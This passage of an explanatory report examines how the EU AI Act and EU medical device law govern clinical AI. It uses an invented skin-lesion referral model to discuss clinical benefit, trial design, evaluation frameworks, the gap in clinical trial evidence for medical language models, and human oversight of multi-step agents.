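- Device law does not fully address risks such as biased training data and unequal results between patient groups.
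- Device law mainly binds manufacturers, so hospitals would lose clear duties on monitoring, training and proper use.
- Each sector would have to rebuild the safeguards separately, which would fragment the law instead of simplifying it.

The May 2026 compromise kept medical devices under the Act. MedTech Europe says the member states' position in the Council prevailed and only industrial AI won an exemption. It immediately named the revision of the MDR and IVDR as the next opportunity.

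The Commission had proposed that revision in December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the revision was reopening a decision Parliament and the Council had just taken.

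Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council must both approve it.

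Both trade associations have a commercial interest in the outcome, since one represents companies that pay for assessments and the other organisations that carry them out. MedTech Europe is right that duplication is costly, but the Act already lets manufacturers use one file and one assessment procedure, so much of the extra work comes from the requirements themselves. Its claim that those requirements add nothing to safety is hard to reconcile with MDCG 2025-6, which says that device law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

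The scholars' first point is weaker than when they wrote it. The Omnibus has since postponed the rules for devices, so direct application doesn't protect patients now either. Their point about hospitals is stronger. Moving the manufacturer's requirements into device law could preserve every safeguard in Articles 9 to 15 and still leave nobody with a duty to train the GPs or act on the log. The choice of statute matters less than whether equivalent duties, including those for deployers, take effect before the old ones stop applying.

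### What each outcome would mean for voluntary evaluations

If the Act continues to apply directly, the headings of a voluntary evaluation will match those of the later assessment, although the hospital would still have to build a quality management system and be assessed by a notified body. If the Commission used its power to limit overlapping requirements, the evidence would belong in the corresponding part of the device file.

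If the AI Act's requirements move into device law with the same content, teams will have to relabel their evidence more thoroughly. A test of whether GPs notice the model's errors would address the same requirement under a different article number. A team can prepare by storing each result under a plain description of the test, with the legal reference in a separate field.

Voluntary evaluations would become most important if the Act's requirements stopped applying before device law replaced them. For a time, no binding rule might explicitly require a manufacturer to examine its training data for bias or a hospital to appoint trained overseers. Buyers could partly fill this gap by writing Articles 9 to 15 into their contracts, which would bind the supplier. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether device makers could still rely on Article 4a when they use sensitive data to look for bias.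 If they could not, the hospital would need another legal basis under data protection law before comparing the model's results by skin type.

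## What the Act's structure leaves out of a medical evaluation

Whichever law the seven requirements end up in, they leave out the basic medical question of whether patients are better off. Suppose the invented skin-lesion model met every limit that the hospital set, including those for dark skin and automation bias, but GPs referred 85 of every 100 melanomas with or without it and referred twice as many harmless lesions when they used it. The hospital would have controlled the risks, audited the data, kept a complete log and written accurate instructions, but patients would only have more needless appointments and a longer queue.

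None of the seven articles requires evidence that patients do better with the system than without it. A system can have low risk and "appropriate" accuracy without benefiting patients. Article 9 comes closest to requiring such evidence, because a longer queue is a foreseeable risk to health, but keeping a harm small does not produce a benefit.

For commercial devices, device law covers the question of clinical benefit. *MDCG 2025-6*, guidance endorsed by the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, notes that the AI Act does not explicitly use the term "clinical evaluation". The guidance refers manufacturers to the MDR and IVDR for evidence of clinical benefit. An article on the legal website Mondaq explains that the Act adds no requirements for clinical investigations. Manufacturers have to satisfy both the Act and device law, but a voluntary evaluator who uses only Articles 9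 to 15 of the Act can miss the question of benefit.

Solaiman (2025) goes further in *From Bench to Bedside*, arguing that the Act's protections have little relevance to health care and that existing frameworks almost completely disregard the patient. The first claim is too strong, since a test of sensitivity by skin type matters to patients. The second is more convincing, because none of the seven articles requires a patient's informed consent or gives a harmed patient a route to redress, both of which Solaiman wants AI governance to include.

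### Clinical evaluation under device law

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, defines clinical evaluation as a planned, continuous process of collecting and assessing clinical data to verify a device's safety and performance, including its clinical benefits. For software, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence into three parts.

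| Part | What the manufacturer has to show | Evidence for the skin-lesion model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Accepted science links the software's output to the medical condition | Published research on how melanomas look |
| Technical performance | The software reliably and accurately produces the intended output from its inputs | Replay test of the log, test on blurred photographs |
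| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant for the intended patients, users and setting | Sensitivity, specificity, reader study, and later a study in GP practices |

The manufacturer must provide separate evidence for each claimed benefit. The guidance gives the example of an app that measures sleep quality and also claims to predict whether a breathing device will help people with sleep apnoea. Research links sleep quality to general well-being but doesn't establish that sleep quality predicts whether the device will help, so the manufacturer needs new clinical data for that claim. The hospital would likewise need separate evidence that its model finds more melanomas and that it reduces needless referrals.

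Under the MDR, a clinical benefit is a positive impact on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. An impact on health must be measurable in outcomes that matter to patients, which can include outcomes related to diagnosis. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that the benefit of software may lie in providing accurate medical information, because the patient's outcome depends on later care. It says that manufacturers may need a prospective study if the output affects decisions about patients, as a referral tool's does, while existing data may be enough in other cases. Device law therefore requires manufacturers to address benefit explicitly, but they may be able to do so without showing that anyone received treatment earlier.

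### A study of referrals and treatment

The hospital could test whether the model leads to earlier treatment by running a randomised trial in which half of the GP practices use it and half continue as usual. It should randomise whole practices rather than individual patients, because GPs who have used the model on some patients may then judge their other patients differently. The two groups should also refer to separate dermatology clinics. If they shared one, the model's false alarms would lengthen the queue for both groups and the comparison would not show that harm.

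The trial would measure:

- the share of melanomas that GPs refer at the first visit
- the time from that visit to removal
- the thickness of the melanomas at removal
- the number of referrals for each melanoma found

The hospital would have to follow all patients through a cancer registry, including those the GPs did not refer, because nobody knows at first which melanomas the GPs overlooked.

Suppose GPs refer 80% of melanomas without the model, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of melanomas needed in each group is:

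n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, n is 196 melanomas per group. Patients in the same practice resemble each other, which might raise the number by a fifth, to about 235 per group or 470 in total. If 1% of lesions are melanomas, the trial needs 47,000 lesions, or 94 practices that each see 500.

Measuring referrals alone could mislead. Suppose that without the model, GPs refer 80 of 100 melanomas. Surgeons remove those 80 after three weeks and the other 20 after 40 weeks, so the average wait is 10.4 weeks. With the model, GPs refer 90, but false alarms lengthen the wait for referred patients to six weeks. The average falls to 9.4 weeks, although the 80 patients whom GPs would have referred anyway wait twice as long. If the wait for referred patients grew to eight weeks, the average would rise to 11.2 weeks, so the model would delay treatment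 on average even though GPs referred more melanomas.

Such a trial is a clinical investigation under the MDR, with its own legal and ethical requirements, and few research groups could afford it. A group that can't run one should still add "benefit to patients" as an eighth heading in its evaluation and record "not shown" under it.

### What the medical frameworks add

Several frameworks from medical researchers and regulators cover some of what the Act omits. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between legal obligations, good practice over a system's life, and guidance on reporting studies. The distinction matters because a team can fully follow a reporting guideline and still report that its model performs badly.

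| Framework | Kind | What it covers | What it adds to Articles 9 to 15 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Law | Risks, data, documents, logs, instructions, oversight, accuracy and security | – | Benefit to patients |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting checklist | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Details of patients, sample size, missing data and analysis that let others judge the study | Whether the results are good enough |
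| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting guideline | Small, early studies in live clinical use | How clinicians used the system, what went wrong, and what the team changed during the study | Proof of benefit, which needs larger studies |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Recommendations for trustworthy design | Fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability | Early involvement of users, tests at several sites, evaluation of clinical usefulness | Pass marks |
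| Good machine learning practice (2021, international version 2025) | Ten principles from device regulators | Development and monitoring of devices that use machine learning | Focus on how well the clinician and the model perform together | Detailed test methods |

The frameworks overlap, but the hospital can avoid duplicate work by using each at a different stage. FUTURE-AI is most useful during planning, when the hospital can still change the design. TRIPOD+AI applies to the test on 2,000 stored photographs. If the model passes that test and meets any numerical thresholds, DECIDE-AI applies to a pilot in a few practices. The randomised trial would follow CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI. The regulators' principles can serve as a final check.

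The hospital can add a column to its single results table that lists every framework item each test addresses, so it does not have to repeat a test for another framework. For example, sensitivity by skin type is relevant to Articles 10, 13 and 15, to fairness in FUTURE-AI and to subgroup reporting in TRIPOD+AI.

### How rarely researchers study clinical use

Most research on medical language models does not reach a clinical trial. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, September 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 in PubMed, a database of medical research. Quarterly output grew from 52 records to 2,346. Only 296 records, or 2.5%, counted as "trial-grade": 84 randomised trials, four other clinical trials and 208 observational studies.

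| Field | Records | Trial-grade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 11,628 | 296 | 2.5% |
| Support for scientific research | 1,390 | 7 | 0.5% |
| Systems that act in several steps | 678 | 7 | 1.0% |
| Medical question answering | 835 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Summaries of medical conversations | 54 | 5 | 9.3% |

The 2.5% figure is only a rough guide. The total includes reviews and commentaries, which can't be trials, and PubMed's labels may miss some trials. On the other hand, the label "observational study" doesn't guarantee that researchers followed patients forward in time. The survey also covered few computer science venues, and the team registered it only after finishing the analysis.

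The research is also falling behind the technology. The average time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication grew from about four months to 18 months. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept studying the same mix of models. In the median randomised trial, the model was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint.

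The survey suggests that randomised trials test older models because of which models researchers choose, rather than because trials are slow. About 62% of the trials studied a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models about as recent as those in other studies, though this group included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model with a newer one. That would keep the evidence current, but the hospital would have to repeat the affected tests after each replacement.

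### Systems that act in several steps

There is little trial evidence on systems that act in several steps, and the Act's wording fits them less well. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a prediction from a recommendation, a decision and its execution. Article 14 lists five abilities an overseer must have, and two of them concern a single output: interpreting it, and disregarding or overriding it. The Act therefore arguably provides for oversight of an output but not of a chain of actions.

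Suppose the hospital turned its model into an agent that assesses the photograph, finds the patient's record, writes the referral letter, books the appointment and messages the patient. If each of the five steps succeeded 98% of the time and errors were independent, about one case in ten would contain an error. A GP can disregard "benign" on a screen, but if the agent has already told the patient not to worry, it is too late for the GP to override it.

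The argument is right about those two abilities but too strong for the Act as a whole. The Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions as outputs. Article 14 also requires that people can monitor the system and stop it, and Article 12 requires a log of events. The articles lack guidance on which steps need approval in advance. The hospital could require the GP's approval before any action that is hard to reverse, such as messaging the patient, and test complete cases as well as single steps. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, many runs reached an acceptable diagnosis after a potentially harmful decision, which a check of only the final result would miss.

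Eide and Holt (November 2026), in *CRAB-H*, propose certifying a system for a particular task. They write about care robots, which might deliver meals and also help patients out of bed, although only the second task is likely to injure someone if it goes wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a profile of the task, independent of any robot, with the abilities it requires, the evidence that counts and the conditions of use.
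2. Test the robot and grade each ability.
3. Certify the robot only if it reaches the required level on every critical ability.
4. Where assessors can't grade an ability consistently, replace certification of that ability with operating rules, such as human supervision.

The example is moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. The robot must notice when the patient tilts more than 8 degrees from the planned path and begin supporting them within 150 milliseconds. A hypothetical robot does well on force control, positioning and communication but fails because it reaches only level 2 of 4 on fall detection. Like the hospital's separate limits, this rule prevents strong results in some areas from offsetting a weak result in another, which a total score would allow.

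The proposal is still far from usable as a certificate. Eide and Holt evaluated no robot, have not published the accident records behind their general list of abilities, and work for a company that develops governance tools. Their profile allows no missed falls but requires tests with only 15 simulated falls. As they acknowledge, a robot that detected all 15 could still miss nearly one in five falls. They also state that their method does not replace assessment under the MDR.

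The task profile is still a useful idea for a voluntary evaluation. For the referral agent, the hospital could require the right patient, the right body site in the letter, an appointment within two weeks and an immediate stop when the GP cancels. Each condition would have its own limit, and meeting three could not make up for failing the fourth.

### Whether a legal structure encourages box-ticking

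*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) urges developers and hospitals to apply the Act early, but warns against superficial "box ticking". A team might appear compliant without finding or reducing any harm, and extra paperwork could make clinical work less flexible. A voluntary evaluation is probably more likely to gain unearned credibility, because citing article numbers makes the results look official even though no authority has checked them. A disclaimer of legal conformity will not correct that impression for readers who skip it.

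Using the Act's fixed list of requirements makes selective reporting harder, since a team that left out an unfavorable reader study would leave a visible gap under Article 14, on human oversight. But the list only reveals when a whole subject is missing. Under Article 15, which covers accuracy, a team could still report overall accuracy and omit sensitivity unless it had committed to its measures before testing.

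There is little evidence for either side. Tao and colleagues concluded that online compliance checkers may create a false sense of compliance, but they did not measure what users believed. Brodersen and colleagues cite research in which ethical assessments improved AI systems and increased trust, but they acknowledge that evidence on long-term performance and public trust in clinical use is limited. They also write on behalf of an initiative and recommend its assessment method.

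The evaluation-gap survey offers indirect evidence on the effect of fixed lists. Among records that named a model, the share that also gave a version or similar detail rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Reporting guidelines that require this information may have contributed, but the survey can't separate their effect from other causes. Only half of the randomised trials gave such details, although CONSORT-AI has required the algorithm's version since 2020. The survey covered only titles and abstracts, so some of the remaining trials may give the version in the full text.

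An experiment could test both arguments. Researchers could give 40 teams the same model with a hidden weakness, such as poor sensitivity on dark skin, and have half of them organise their evaluation by the seven articles. Comparing how many reports from each half disclose the weakness would test whether the list prevents selective reporting. Showing doctors the same reports with and without article numbers would test whether the numbers create unearned trust. If the numbers increased trust but the list did not increase disclosure, teams would do better to leave the Act out of their reports.
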